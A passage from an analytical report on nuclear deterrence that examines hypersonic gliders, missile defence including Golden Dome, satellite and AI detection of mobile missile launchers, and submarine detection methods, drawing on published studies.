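Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States could also relax the rule by accepting two infrared signals, one from the rocket launch and one from the hot glider, which separate satellite systems could detect. A glider takes about 28 minutes to cover a similar distance, so this would restore perhaps a quarter of an hour of warning. The two signals would be somewhat less independent, because a flaw common to infrared sensors, or an attack on the satellites, could affect both. It is uncertain whether Russia insists on radar confirmation. If it does not, gliders shorten its warning by less.

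Hypersonic gliders reduce warning time most for countries without infrared satellites. Wright and Tracy estimate that ground radars could detect shorter-range gliders at a distance of about 400 km or more, which leaves two to four minutes of warning at Mach 6 to 10. A ballistic missile with the same 1,200 km range as the DF-17 would climb to roughly 300 km, where a radar near the target could detect it early in its flight.

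### What is it aimed at, and what does it carry?

Warning officers can work out where a ballistic warhead will land 10 to 20 minutes before it arrives, but they cannot do this for a glider that may still turn. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a limited attack on an isolated factory, meant to signal resolve, that the victim mistakes for an attack on a command centre or a nearby city. The uncertainty narrows as the glider slows. Tracy and Wright calculate that once it becomes too cool for the newer satellites to detect, it can travel at most another 400 km forward or 200 km to the side. It could still land anywhere in an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

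Fetter and Sankaran argue that this uncertainty is dangerous only if the victim intends to retaliate before the weapons land, and that it might even encourage leaders to wait. They are right about a government that trusts its forces and command system to survive. A government that thinks it could be destroyed within ten minutes has less reason to wait, and is also the most likely to launch on warning.

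A country under attack may also not know whether the warhead is nuclear. The United States pursued long-range gliders partly to avoid this problem. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon wanted to hit distant targets, such as terrorist groups, quickly with conventional weapons. But its long-range ballistic missiles carry only nuclear warheads, so another country might have mistaken a conventional launch for the start of a nuclear war. The Pentagon abandoned a plan to put conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles for this reason. Gliders seemed safer because they follow a visibly different path.

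That distinction works only while gliders are conventional. Avangard is nuclear-armed, and Fetter and Sankaran describe Russia and China as developing gliders that can carry either type of warhead. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons* says this adds uncertainty to an already unpredictable threat. The United States has no nuclear gliders, so a Russian or Chinese officer who identifies an American glider can reasonably infer a conventional warhead, but an American officer tracking a Chinese glider cannot, even though most Chinese glide missiles have only conventional missions. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the three Oreshnik firings at it reveal little about how a nuclear-armed state would interpret such a launch.

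### The case that they make nuclear war more likely

Ellison and colleagues call the hypersonic missile perhaps "the quintessential first strike weapon" of this century and report that the experts they surveyed ranked it first for first-strike tasks. They worry most about decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Drawing on work that includes Dean Wilkening's 2019 article *Hypersonic Weapons and Strategic Stability*, they argue that missiles aimed at leaders or the command system leave extremely little time for decisions. Leaders who expect to lose control of their weapons within minutes may fire them first or adopt launch on warning. Ellison and colleagues think the danger will grow if more countries acquire these missiles, especially in rivalries where deterrence is already fragile.

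In the survival formula, decapitation reduces the chance that orders get through, so it could defeat an arsenal that is otherwise safe. Gliders are only one source of this serious danger. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, or one fired from a submarine close offshore, would reach the same capital sooner than a glider. Ellison and colleagues accept that American, Russian or Chinese warning systems would almost certainly detect a surprise attack. Gliders add most to the danger where the attacker must get around radars or through the interceptors that guard a capital.

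A second fear is that a state could use conventional gliders against a rival's nuclear forces and expect the war to stay conventional. The rival would lose part of its deterrent and would have to decide whether to use the rest. The damage from such a strike would depend heavily on the target. Bombers on an airfield, warning radars and communications stations are fixed and fairly fragile, so a few accurate conventional warheads could seriously damage them. Mobile launchers are much harder to destroy. A conventional warhead has to land almost on top of one, and it isn't practical to barrage a wide area with conventional warheads as one could with nuclear ones, so the glider would need a nearly exact location, updated in flight.

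Fear of a disarming strike can do harm even where physics makes such a strike impractical, so Ellison and colleagues urge European governments to be open about how they intend to use hypersonic weapons.

### The case that they make retaliation more certain

Fetter and Sankaran argue, by contrast, that gliders should strengthen deterrence because they can evade missile defences. The United States has two systems for intercepting missiles in the middle of their flight, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense in silos and the SM-3 interceptor on ships. Both steer towards the warhead with infrared sensors, which air friction would blind below about 100 km, so neither can intercept a long-range glider flying at 40 to 50 km. Fetter and Sankaran think this is probably the main reason Russia and China want long-range nuclear gliders. They reason that a country that knows its surviving weapons will get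 through has less reason to fire early or to build more of them.

Interceptors that work at lower altitudes protect much smaller areas. THAAD, an American system for the upper edge of the atmosphere, cannot intercept missiles below an altitude of 40 km and has a range of only about 200 km. Patriot interceptors can engage a glider during its final dive, but each battery protects an area only a few tens of kilometres in radius.

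Whether Patriot can intercept a hypersonic glider depends on their speeds. An interceptor generally needs two to three times the sideways acceleration of its target, and sideways acceleration increases with the square of speed. After allowing for mass and shape, Wright and Tracy find that the interceptor must fly at least about as fast as the glider. The best Patriot interceptor reaches roughly Mach 6. A glider that starts its dive at Mach 10 stays above Mach 6 for much of the way down and should escape, but slower gliders are vulnerable. To still be flying at Mach 10 after a 1,000 km glide, a glider must begin at about Mach 13, which requires a bigger rocket.

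But the same evidence weakens the claim that gliders matter much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) argued that they offer no significant new capability against existing defences. Midcourse interceptors seem unable to hit gliders, so the argument makes more sense as a comparison with ballistic missiles, which can already release decoys that those interceptors struggle to tell from warheads. Ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads can also dodge Patriot, and the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2023 that gliders could cost a third more than these missiles. If ordinary missiles already get through, gliders add little to the certainty of retaliation, so their stabilising value depends on how good missile defence becomes.

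### What Golden Dome could change

Current American missile defences are weak. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades, but no system has proved able to intercept even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. The article predicts that, for the next 15 years, the midcourse system will cope reliably with only a few missiles carrying simple countermeasures.

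In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, against all types of missile from all adversaries. The plan has since narrowed. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would use existing systems against a decapitation strike or an attack by a "rogue nation". Newer technologies, such as directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035. A defence that protects leaders could reduce the pressure to launch on warning. The first stage might therefore be stabilising if it stayed at that size, but Russia and China have no guarantee that it will.

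The most ambitious part is a fleet of armed satellites that would hit missiles in the boost phase, the three to five minutes while their rockets are burning. Gliders use the same kind of rocket, so a system that worked would destroy them before they began to glide, and flying under midcourse interceptors would no longer help.

A fleet of interceptors in orbit is very expensive because a satellite low enough to reach a rising missile in time cannot stay above one place, so most of the fleet is always out of reach. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to the reasoning quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the United States needs 20 interceptors within reach to shoot twice at each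 of ten missiles, and 7,800 in orbit to guarantee those 20. Each lasts about five years, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 over 20 years. The space layer alone would cost $743 billion. If the fleet grows in proportion to the attack, that is about $74 billion for every extra missile launched at the same time. The CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with their present forces.

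Guetlein puts the whole programme at $185 billion over ten years, which suggests a smaller system, and has said he will not build the space interceptors if they prove unaffordable. He announced in August that 12 contractors had passed the first tests. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* says Bloomberg has since reported that the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and four other firms from parts of the competition over their results at that stage. Trump asked Congress for an extra $18 billion for 2027, which the Republican leader in the Senate called unlikely, and the Democrats who take over Congress in January have questioned both the cost and the need. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported that the programme's head had warned the effort would probably end without additional funding.

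The Pentagon is also developing the Glide Phase Interceptor, a weapon designed specifically to hit gliders before they begin their dive. US Navy ships would launch it. Cuts had delayed delivery to 2035, but Congress then provided another $475 million, and the Missile Defense Agency now expects the first interceptor in 2031. The preliminary design review will not take place until 2028. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looks to demo hypersonic weapon interceptor in 2027* describes a stopgap, Project Maverick, that the agency hopes to demonstrate in 2027.

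*Complex Air Defense*, a study by Karako and Dahlgren funded partly by the missile-makers Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, argues that the features that make hypersonic weapons attractive may also be the key to defeating them. The argument has some merit, because a glider is hot, loses speed with every turn and spends a long time in air where an interceptor can steer. But the interceptor would meet the glider before its dive has slowed it, so it must be considerably faster than today's interceptors, which is very hard to achieve against gliders travelling at intercontinental speeds.

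For now, Russia does not need gliders to guarantee retaliation, and China probably does not need them if most of its forces survive. A first strike could change that for China. War on the Rocks notes that some experts want a limited defence against, among other things, a "ragged retaliation", meaning whatever an enemy could still launch after being hit. A defence that could engage ten missiles at once would be almost irrelevant against China's full arsenal, but it would matter against the 22 mobile launchers that CSIS estimates would survive at most. Chinese planners who take that risk seriously have good reason to put nuclear warheads on long-range gliders. If they built hundreds, they would also recreate the Minot problem for the United States, whose president would have two minutes or less to decide after the radars confirmed an attack.

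## Using AI and satellites to find mobile missiles

Mobile launchers survive by moving and hiding, so an attacker has to detect each one by satellite, tell it apart from ordinary traffic, track it, and hit it before it drives off. AI matters mostly for recognising and tracking launchers, because satellites collect far more data than people could look through.

In peacetime an attacker can skip most of the search for mobile launchers. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep them in garrisons at fixed, known positions. The search becomes important once a crisis has started and the launchers have dispersed.

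### What the sensors can detect

Imaging satellites have become much cheaper and their pictures sharper. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s weighed 1,800 kg, cost $200 million to build and showed details about 10 metres across. A SkySat, from the American company Planet, weighs 110 kg, costs less than $5 million and shows details of half a metre. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and the company plans to raise that to 30. It also has more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that photograph the whole Earth daily at 4-metre resolution. A launcher about 20 metres long and 3 metres wide would fill roughly four pixels in a daily picture and 240 in a SkySat picture.

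With six pictures a day, one every four hours, a launcher moving at 60 km/h could travel 240 km between pictures. With 30 pictures a day, the gap shrinks to 48 minutes and the distance to 48 km.

These figures apply only when the satellite can see the ground. Optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and places on land have both for about 30% of all hours. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at the same time in only 64 of 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage would pose no significant threat to a large country's nuclear forces.

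Serious arguments that launchers can be tracked depend on radar because it works at night and through cloud. An imaging radar (synthetic aperture radar) combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to produce a picture of the ground, as if it had one very long antenna. A moving-target radar separates moving vehicles from the stationary ground using the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of an echo from something that is approaching or receding.

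Detecting a launcher's movement by radar is hard from orbit. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 km per second, some 450 times as fast as a launcher on a road, so its own motion shifts the radar echo far more than the launcher's does. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has still detected passenger vehicles moving at as little as 8 km/h. A stopped vehicle produces no such signal and has to be found in images instead.

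In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office assessed options for a military radar constellation to track mobile launchers. The most capable option had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, plus $33–49 billion to operate for 20 years. It would have imaged a given area at 1-metre resolution only 20 to 40% of the time, and tracked fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67% of the time on the most optimistic assumptions. Imaging the area 75% of the time would have required 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

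Commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18, each weighing 85 kg and able to show details of 25 cm. These small satellites have less power and smaller antennas than the large ones that the CBO priced at about $1 billion each in 2007, so they scan about a hundredth as much ground. Matching one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones, at a total cost of $0.5–1 billion. The price of a satellite has fallen about a hundredfold, but the cost of scanning a square kilometre has fallen by at most about half.

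The small satellites do change how often one passes overhead. Matching the scanning capacity of the CBO's 21 satellites would take about 2,000 small ones, costing $10–20 billion before launch. A constellation that large would have seemed unrealistic in 2007, but by April 2024 SpaceX had more than 5,800 Starlink communication satellites in orbit.

A group of signals satellites can also locate the source of a radio transmission by comparing the signal that each receives, so a launcher or command vehicle with a distinctive signal may be found even if it doesn't appear in any image.

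| Sensor | What it detects | Main limit | What a launcher crew can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Shape and surroundings | Needs daylight and clear sky | Move at night or under cloud; use camouflage |
| Imaging radar | Shape, in any weather | Small satellites scan little ground | Use tunnels, jammers or radar-absorbing material |
| Moving-target radar | Vehicles in motion | Loses a vehicle that stops | Stop |
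| Signals receiver | Radio transmitters | Needs a transmission | Use land lines or very short bursts |

The sensors partly make up for each other's limits. A crew that stops to avoid the moving-target radar is easier to capture with the imaging radar.

### Moving-target radar from space in 2026

The United States used to track ground vehicles with JSTARS, a radar aircraft. In *Moving Target Indications from Space* (2026), an Air & Space Forces Association panel discussion among officials, Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon of the US Space Force recalled that the Air Force had 16 of these aircraft and kept two detachments abroad, each watching an area about the size of West Virginia. Together, the two areas would cover a little over 1% of China. The aircraft also could not fly over China in peacetime, and Gagnon expects that they would not survive off its coast at the start of a war. He says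 their replacement in orbit will eventually work worldwide and around the clock.

Some of that capability already exists. Breaking Defense reported in August 2025 that satellites then in orbit could "enable" ground tracking, although the Space Force had not built them for that purpose, and that the first dedicated satellites might launch in 2028. Dan Stewart of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, told the panel in February that his agency would launch a demonstration later in 2026. *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* (Machi, 2026) reports that by May the NRO had hundreds of satellites in its new low-orbit constellation and described them as supporting the ground-tracking mission.

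*Space Force Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron for Space-Based Target Tracking* (Edwards, 2026) reported the creation of a squadron for the new mission in August. This is apparently the unit that Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* (2026) describes as the Space Force's first operational squadron dedicated to tracking moving targets from space. Northrop Grumman is building the ground-tracking system. Funding is further along for a sister programme to track aircraft. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announced a $4.16 billion award to SpaceX.

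It is unclear how well any of this works against a launcher on a back road. Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems* notes that an earlier attempt, Discoverer II, dates from the late 1990s, and that officials now say the problem is much more under control without explaining why. The obvious reasons are cheaper launches and better electronics, which Gagnon credits to private companies. Neither changes the need for radar power, and a constellation that can follow ships or a column of tanks might still lose a single truck that keeps stopping.

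Gagnon says the programme is needed for a conventional war near China, and wants regional commanders to control the sensors directly. But a radar that can follow a truck carrying an anti-ship missile can also follow one carrying a nuclear missile, and Chinese planners cannot tell which trucks the operators are interested in.

### The false-alarm problem

Photographing China once at half-metre resolution would produce about 38 trillion pixels. Stewart told the panel that the volume of data would be "overwhelming" without more AI and automatic target recognition, software that labels objects in sensor data without a person looking at each one.

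The usual tool is a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Developers show it many labelled pictures of launchers, lorries and buses, and adjust its internal settings until it labels them correctly. They hope it will do as well with new pictures. The American military began using such software on drone video from Iraq and Syria under Project Maven, launched in 2017. In 2018, Reuters described a secret research effort to use AI to anticipate missile launches by North Korea and other countries.

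Software of this kind can be very accurate and still be useless for a first strike, because launchers are so rare. The arithmetic is simple:

false targets per true one = error rate × other vehicles per launcher

Suppose there are a million other vehicles for each launcher, and the software mistakes 0.01% of them for launchers. It would then produce 100 false targets for every true one, a figure Fetter and Sankaran also give, so a vehicle on its list would have about a 1% chance of being a launcher. For a force of 100 launchers, the list would include about 10,000 false targets, more than five times the number of warheads the United States has deployed. The error rate would have to fall to one in a million to produce only one false target per true one.

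The formula slightly favors the attacker because it assumes that the software detects every real launcher. If the software detects only half of them, the ratio doubles to 200.

An attacker can reduce the number of vehicles to check by looking only at heavy lorries. But lorries are the vehicles that most resemble launchers, so the error rate among them will be higher. If there are 10,000 lorries per launcher, a 1% error rate would again produce 100 false alarms per launcher. Searching only near garrisons and known hiding places helps more, provided that the launchers are still there.

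Checking the camera software's results with a second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. If a radar check wrongly passes only 1% of the vehicles that the software has wrongly flagged, 100 false targets become one. But each check also misses some real launchers. If each catches 90% of the launchers it examines, the two together catch 81%, which leaves 19 launchers out of 100 off the list. The benefit also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Radar may rule out a lorry that happens to look like a launcher to the camera, but a decoy designed to resemble a launcher on both sensors will pass both checks.

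The search may still succeed, but the arithmetic shows that the attacker must combine several good sensors with good prior intelligence. The missiles' owner can undo much of the gain by causing the sensors to make the same errors.

### How reliable is the recognition software?

The best-known warning comes from a US Air Force experiment made public in 2021. Developers trained a target-recognition program on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The Air Force then tested it on data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. The program was correct about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

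The misplaced confidence is more troubling than the low accuracy. A commander who believed the 90% figure would expect ten of 100 launchers to escape, when 75 might. If the commander knew the software was right only a quarter of the time, they could allow for it, perhaps by checking each target by hand.

That test is now five years old and doesn't describe current software. Armed forces say little about how their recognition programs cope with camouflage or with vehicles that were absent from the training data, so outsiders have to infer what the programs can do now. Gagnon told the panel in February 2026 that the Space Force was still developing recognition algorithms with industry and "learning today". Pimpale expects AI to transform nuclear strategy, but judges that the general-purpose models of 2026 have poor visual abilities, and attributes this to a shortage of suitable training data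 rather than any intrinsic limit. Both remarks suggest that the work is unfinished, but not how much remains, and the judgement about general-purpose models could soon be out of date.

Even with better software, nobody would have pictures of how Russian or Chinese launchers will look in a nuclear crisis, because both countries may hold back their best concealment in peacetime. Developers can generate artificial pictures of camouflaged launchers, but only with the kinds of camouflage they have thought of.

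Military software has failed against surprises like these before. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot interceptors met Iraqi missiles that were breaking up as they fell, and the debris confused the tracking program. The system needed eleven software changes before it worked against them. Fetter and Sankaran observe that an attacker in a nuclear war would have no time to make such corrections.

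### Keeping track until a weapon arrives

An attacker can avoid many false alarms by watching the garrison gates and following each launcher from the moment it leaves. It then only has to distinguish the launcher from the few vehicles nearby, rather than from a million. Stewart described this as maintaining "custody" of a target, with one satellite or type of sensor handing it over to the next.

Custody is hard to maintain because errors accumulate. Suppose a handover takes place every ten minutes and succeeds 99% of the time. After a day, or 144 handovers, the chance of still tracking a given launcher is about 24%. If each handover succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance is 87%, so about 13 launchers in 100 would be lost. The searcher can find some of them again, but until then they are mixed in with ordinary traffic. Handovers are most likely to fail in towns, forests and tunnels, and a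 launcher's crew can choose a route that passes through them.

A launcher can keep moving while the missile is in flight. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, cites an estimated flight time of 14 minutes for an American submarine missile fired from 4,000 km away. By the barrage arithmetic used earlier, a launcher able to drive in any direction would then require about eight warheads instead of 36. The remaining way to deal with the launcher's movement is to use a weapon that accepts updates in flight, which the United States has so far kept off its nuclear missiles.

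Fetter and Sankaran warn that even satellites that fell far short of continuous tracking, and revealed only the preparations for dispersal, would add to the pressure to strike before the launchers scattered.

### How the owner can hide

During the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose vehicle looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries of this type were on Soviet roads. According to Fetter and Sankaran, no one could have picked out the missile carriers in even the sharpest satellite pictures. They call this anti-simulation, which means disguising a real weapon as something ordinary, so that existing civilian vehicles serve as free decoys and the owner does not have to build imitations of the weapon.

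Ordinary decoys remain useful. If each of 100 launchers had 20 indistinguishable decoys, an attacker who located every object would still need 2,100 warheads to hit each one once, more than the United States has deployed. But the decoys have to leave the garrison, travel with the right escorts and send the right signals, or the software may learn to tell them from real launchers.

Fetter and Sankaran think a missile owner could fairly cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, using generative AI to produce false radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from the real traffic. A signals satellite would then correctly locate hundreds of transmitters, but nearly all of them would be decoys.

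A launcher's owner can also attack the recognition software itself. Researchers have known for more than a decade that adversarial examples, pictures with deliberate changes often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network mislabel what it is shown. In some experiments they altered physical objects, such as stop signs, to fool the software of automated cars. An altered input that fools one network often fools others that different people trained separately. Without stealing the enemy's program, the owner could therefore train its own recogniser, find a paint scheme that defeats it, and hope the scheme also defeats the enemy's. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds the possibility of data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training examples so that the network learns the wrong thing.

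China could not be sure that the paint scheme would fool a classified American system. Researchers in the laboratory could test altered pictures on a network without knowing how it worked, because they could see the labels it returned, but China cannot submit pictures to the American system. The altered pattern must also work from many angles, in changing light, and against radar as well as cameras. According to a review by Fetter and Sankaran, one team defeated 13 recently proposed defences against adversarial examples in 2020, but nobody had found a universal attack or a universal defence.

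The owner therefore cannot be sure that any particular trick will work, but it has the easier task. The attacker has to see through nearly every trick on the first attempt, while the owner can still retaliate if a few launchers stay hidden.

### Does more data lift the fog of war?

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, expects networks of sensors "paired with big data analysis" to expose mobile missiles, and eventually perhaps submarines (*The Standstill Conundrum*, 2021). She thinks the American, Russian, Chinese, British and French forces will all lose their concealment at about the same time, 20 or 25 years after she wrote. Her main evidence is the growth of commercial satellite networks that pass over the same spot several times a day, and software that can analyse what they collect.

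Gottemoeller considers whether equal exposure might be stabilising, since nobody would have an advantage. That seems unlikely, because mutual vulnerability rewards whoever shoots first. She expects that under equal exposure every weapon would have to be on high alert.

In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist doubts that AI and satellites will expose mobile missiles. Lin (2025) explains his reasoning in a sympathetic review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Predictions of perfect battlefield awareness have often failed. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff expected that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That quarter has now passed, and even Israel itself claimed only a third of Iran's launchers in its 2025 campaign.

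Geist has two reasons for thinking that such failures won't simply disappear as the technology matures. One is that data can be wrong or planted by the enemy. An analyst using doubtful data needs a theory of which parts to ignore, and more data of the same kind cannot supply it. If the theory is wrong, extra data can make the answer worse.

His other reason comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how quickly problems get harder as they get larger. Many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule out some arrangements, but each new reading must also be reconciled with all the others, and this work can grow faster than any realistic increase in computing power. The answer could then come too late to use in planning a strike.

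Lin accepts the logic but notes two ways around it. The discouraging results apply to the worst case, and real cases may be much easier. A commander may also accept an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing. Both points are important, since noticing a launcher on a road doesn't require reconstructing the entire battlefield. But an enemy can try to create hard cases deliberately, which is roughly what decoys are for. An approximate answer is also less useful to a commander who needs to know that the list includes every launcher, not just most of them.

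Geist's strongest point is that the side hiding its missiles can adapt too. Many forecasts of vulnerability assume that one side adopts better sensors while the other carries on as before. But an owner knows its own launchers better than the searcher does. It can simulate an attack on itself, see which tricks work and improve them, and Geist argues that AI would be most useful for this. He imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. Bomber crews similarly countered radar with jamming and low-level flight.

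The argument is strong for Russia and China, which have the money and engineers to keep adapting. It is weaker on timing, because if a satellite network improved quickly and in secret, a country with mobile missiles might remain exposed for some years before it knew it had to respond.

### Would much more capable AI tip the balance?

Some writers think the danger lies in this interval. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have suggested that a great power on the way to superintelligent AI could gain a window for a disarming strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents their view as the opposite of Geist's. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a related argument about one country having a large lead over another.

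Pimpale argues that the hardware for a disarming strike, such as dense radar constellations and space-based interceptors, mostly relies on known technology that costs too much. If AI did most of the design and engineering work, the cost of each unit might fall by orders of magnitude. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, with only the United States or China as the possible attacker. Satellites and image analysis would locate most dispersed launchers, and thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space would shoot down missiles launched by those that survived. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could reach this capability in two to five years.

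The scenario is most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, when the launchers are in garrison and the attacker hardly needs to search for them. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could land in under ten minutes, while leaders might need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a response. A country could make such an attack less effective by keeping some of its launchers dispersed at all times, though this would take more fuel, crews and security. Pimpale accepts that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, and that the plan depends on missile defence because some weapons would survive.

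The disagreement with Geist is then about speed. Pimpale expects the side with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the other side can devise new ones. This is plausible for software, where AI has been advancing faster than the scenario assumes, but much less plausible for hardware. An attacker must build, launch and test thousands of satellites and interceptors without alarming its rival, while the defender needs tunnels, lorries and radio transmitters. Pimpale notes that even unlimited intelligence would eventually have to wait for physical experiments, which would delay the attacker more than the defender.

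Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who work on technology and national security, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. They are probably right about large arsenals. Better intelligence doesn't remove a missile's flight time, and an attacker who has found 95 of 100 launchers can't know that only five remain. But Pimpale's work suggests that today's satellite prices are a poor guide to the risk.

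### When an imperfect search is enough to cause harm

Chyba thinks a tracking system would first become credible against North Korea, and much later, if ever, against Russia or China. But he argues that even an imperfect and vulnerable system would probably be destabilising, because the countries being watched would plan for the worst. They might do so even if the satellites' owner openly used them for other purposes, since it could change its mind.

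Countries with mobile missiles could respond to better tracking in several ways, some more dangerous than others. Building decoys makes a first strike harder, which is good for crisis stability, but it also makes launchers harder to count for arms control. Jamming, blinding or hacking the satellites also protects the launchers, but in a crisis the United States might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. A government that no longer believed it could hide its mobile missiles might decide to launch them on warning, as others already plan to do with silo-based ones.

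Governments that lose confidence in their second strike could also change how they use AI in their nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026) cautions that it is still early, but judges that states more confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that make machine-speed escalation more likely.

Chyba suggests that states could refrain from building satellite constellations large and capable enough to threaten mobile missiles. A limit would be easy to check, because anyone with good telescopes and radars can count satellites and determine their orbits. But the United States wants these satellites for finding ships and vehicles in a conventional war, and would have to give up some of that advantage to reassure China about its nuclear missiles.

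## Detecting ballistic missile submarines

Seawater absorbs light and radio waves, so the satellites that threaten mobile launchers can detect very little of a submerged submarine. Searchers must rely on sound or much fainter traces, and bring a sensor fairly close to a vessel that could be almost anywhere in an ocean. Strategists therefore regard ballistic missile submarines as the most survivable nuclear force. Gottemoeller, in *The Standstill Conundrum*, describes them as "a kind of insurance policy", available to retaliate whatever happens on land.

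A breakthrough in detection would matter more at sea than on land. In the survival formula, nearly all of a patrolling submarine's protection comes from a very low *f*, the chance of being found, because an enemy already following it could probably destroy it. Each successful attack would also destroy more weapons than one on land. The United States keeps more than half of its deployed warheads on little more than a dozen submarines, so it could lose dozens of warheads with a single submarine. A navy could also sink submarines one by one with conventional torpedoes during a conventional war, which would leave some states with almost no deterrent.

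### Sound

A nuclear-powered submarine makes noise with its propeller and the machinery that turns reactor heat into motion. Passive sonar, an array of underwater microphones, can pick up this noise without giving away its own position. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects sound to remain the most important signal for the next 20 years.

Noise rises steeply with speed. Chinese navy researchers estimated how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, the main passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific:

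| Passive sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

The ranges are wide because temperature, depth and the type of seabed all affect how sound travels, and these vary across the ocean. East of China's Hainan Island, a small shift in direction can change sound loss by 20 to 30 decibels, a hundredfold to a thousandfold change in power. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Stefanick says that such variations can affect detection more than decades of work on quieter submarines.

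Long-term trends are also making submarines harder to detect. Shipping has been raising noise in the Barents Sea by about 10 decibels, or tenfold in intensity, every ten years. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that warming water is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it models. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to detect that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

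Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. One type detects submarines at about 3.5 to 5 km in the Yellow Sea. But a submarine can detect the pulse from much further away and steer clear.

### Waves and laser light

A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake. If the disturbance reaches the surface, it slightly alters the waves, and an imaging radar may pick up the pattern. The effect weakens quickly as a submarine goes deeper or slows down, and missile submarines patrol slowly and deep. Wind also hides the pattern by roughening the sea. American and Soviet researchers worked on radar detection from the 1970s, but Stefanick finds no evidence that a satellite can reliably detect a slow, deep submarine without producing too many false alarms.

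A laser could in principle reach into the upper layers of the sea and reflect off a submarine's hull. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at about 7,000 metres per second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses per second to land about three on a hull 10 metres wide. At 1 joule per pulse, the laser would need 2 kilowatts of power, while laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. Even then, it would not work under cloud, which covers 50 to 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

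### Magnetism and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of distance, so it is a thousand times weaker at ten times the distance. Navies can also demagnetise the hull, and Fetter and Sankaran cite a common assumption that this removes 95 to 99% of its field. Removing 99% would cut the detection range to a little over a fifth of its original value.

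Conventional magnetometers can detect a ballistic missile submarine at a few hundred metres. Quantum sensors exploit the way tiny disturbances change the state of individual particles or superconducting circuits. One of the oldest, the SQUID, dates from 1964 and is about a thousand times more sensitive than a conventional magnetometer. Its range is only ten times longer, or a few kilometres, because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a sensor at the theoretical limit of sensitivity would have a range of perhaps 10 km.

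Even those ranges are possible only if the sensor can distinguish the submarine from the background. The Earth's magnetic field fluctuates naturally by far more than the submarine's signal, and a more sensitive instrument records those fluctuations too. The submarine's owner could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each boat. Detecting the submarine's gravity would be much harder to counter, but would work only within a few hundred metres at best.

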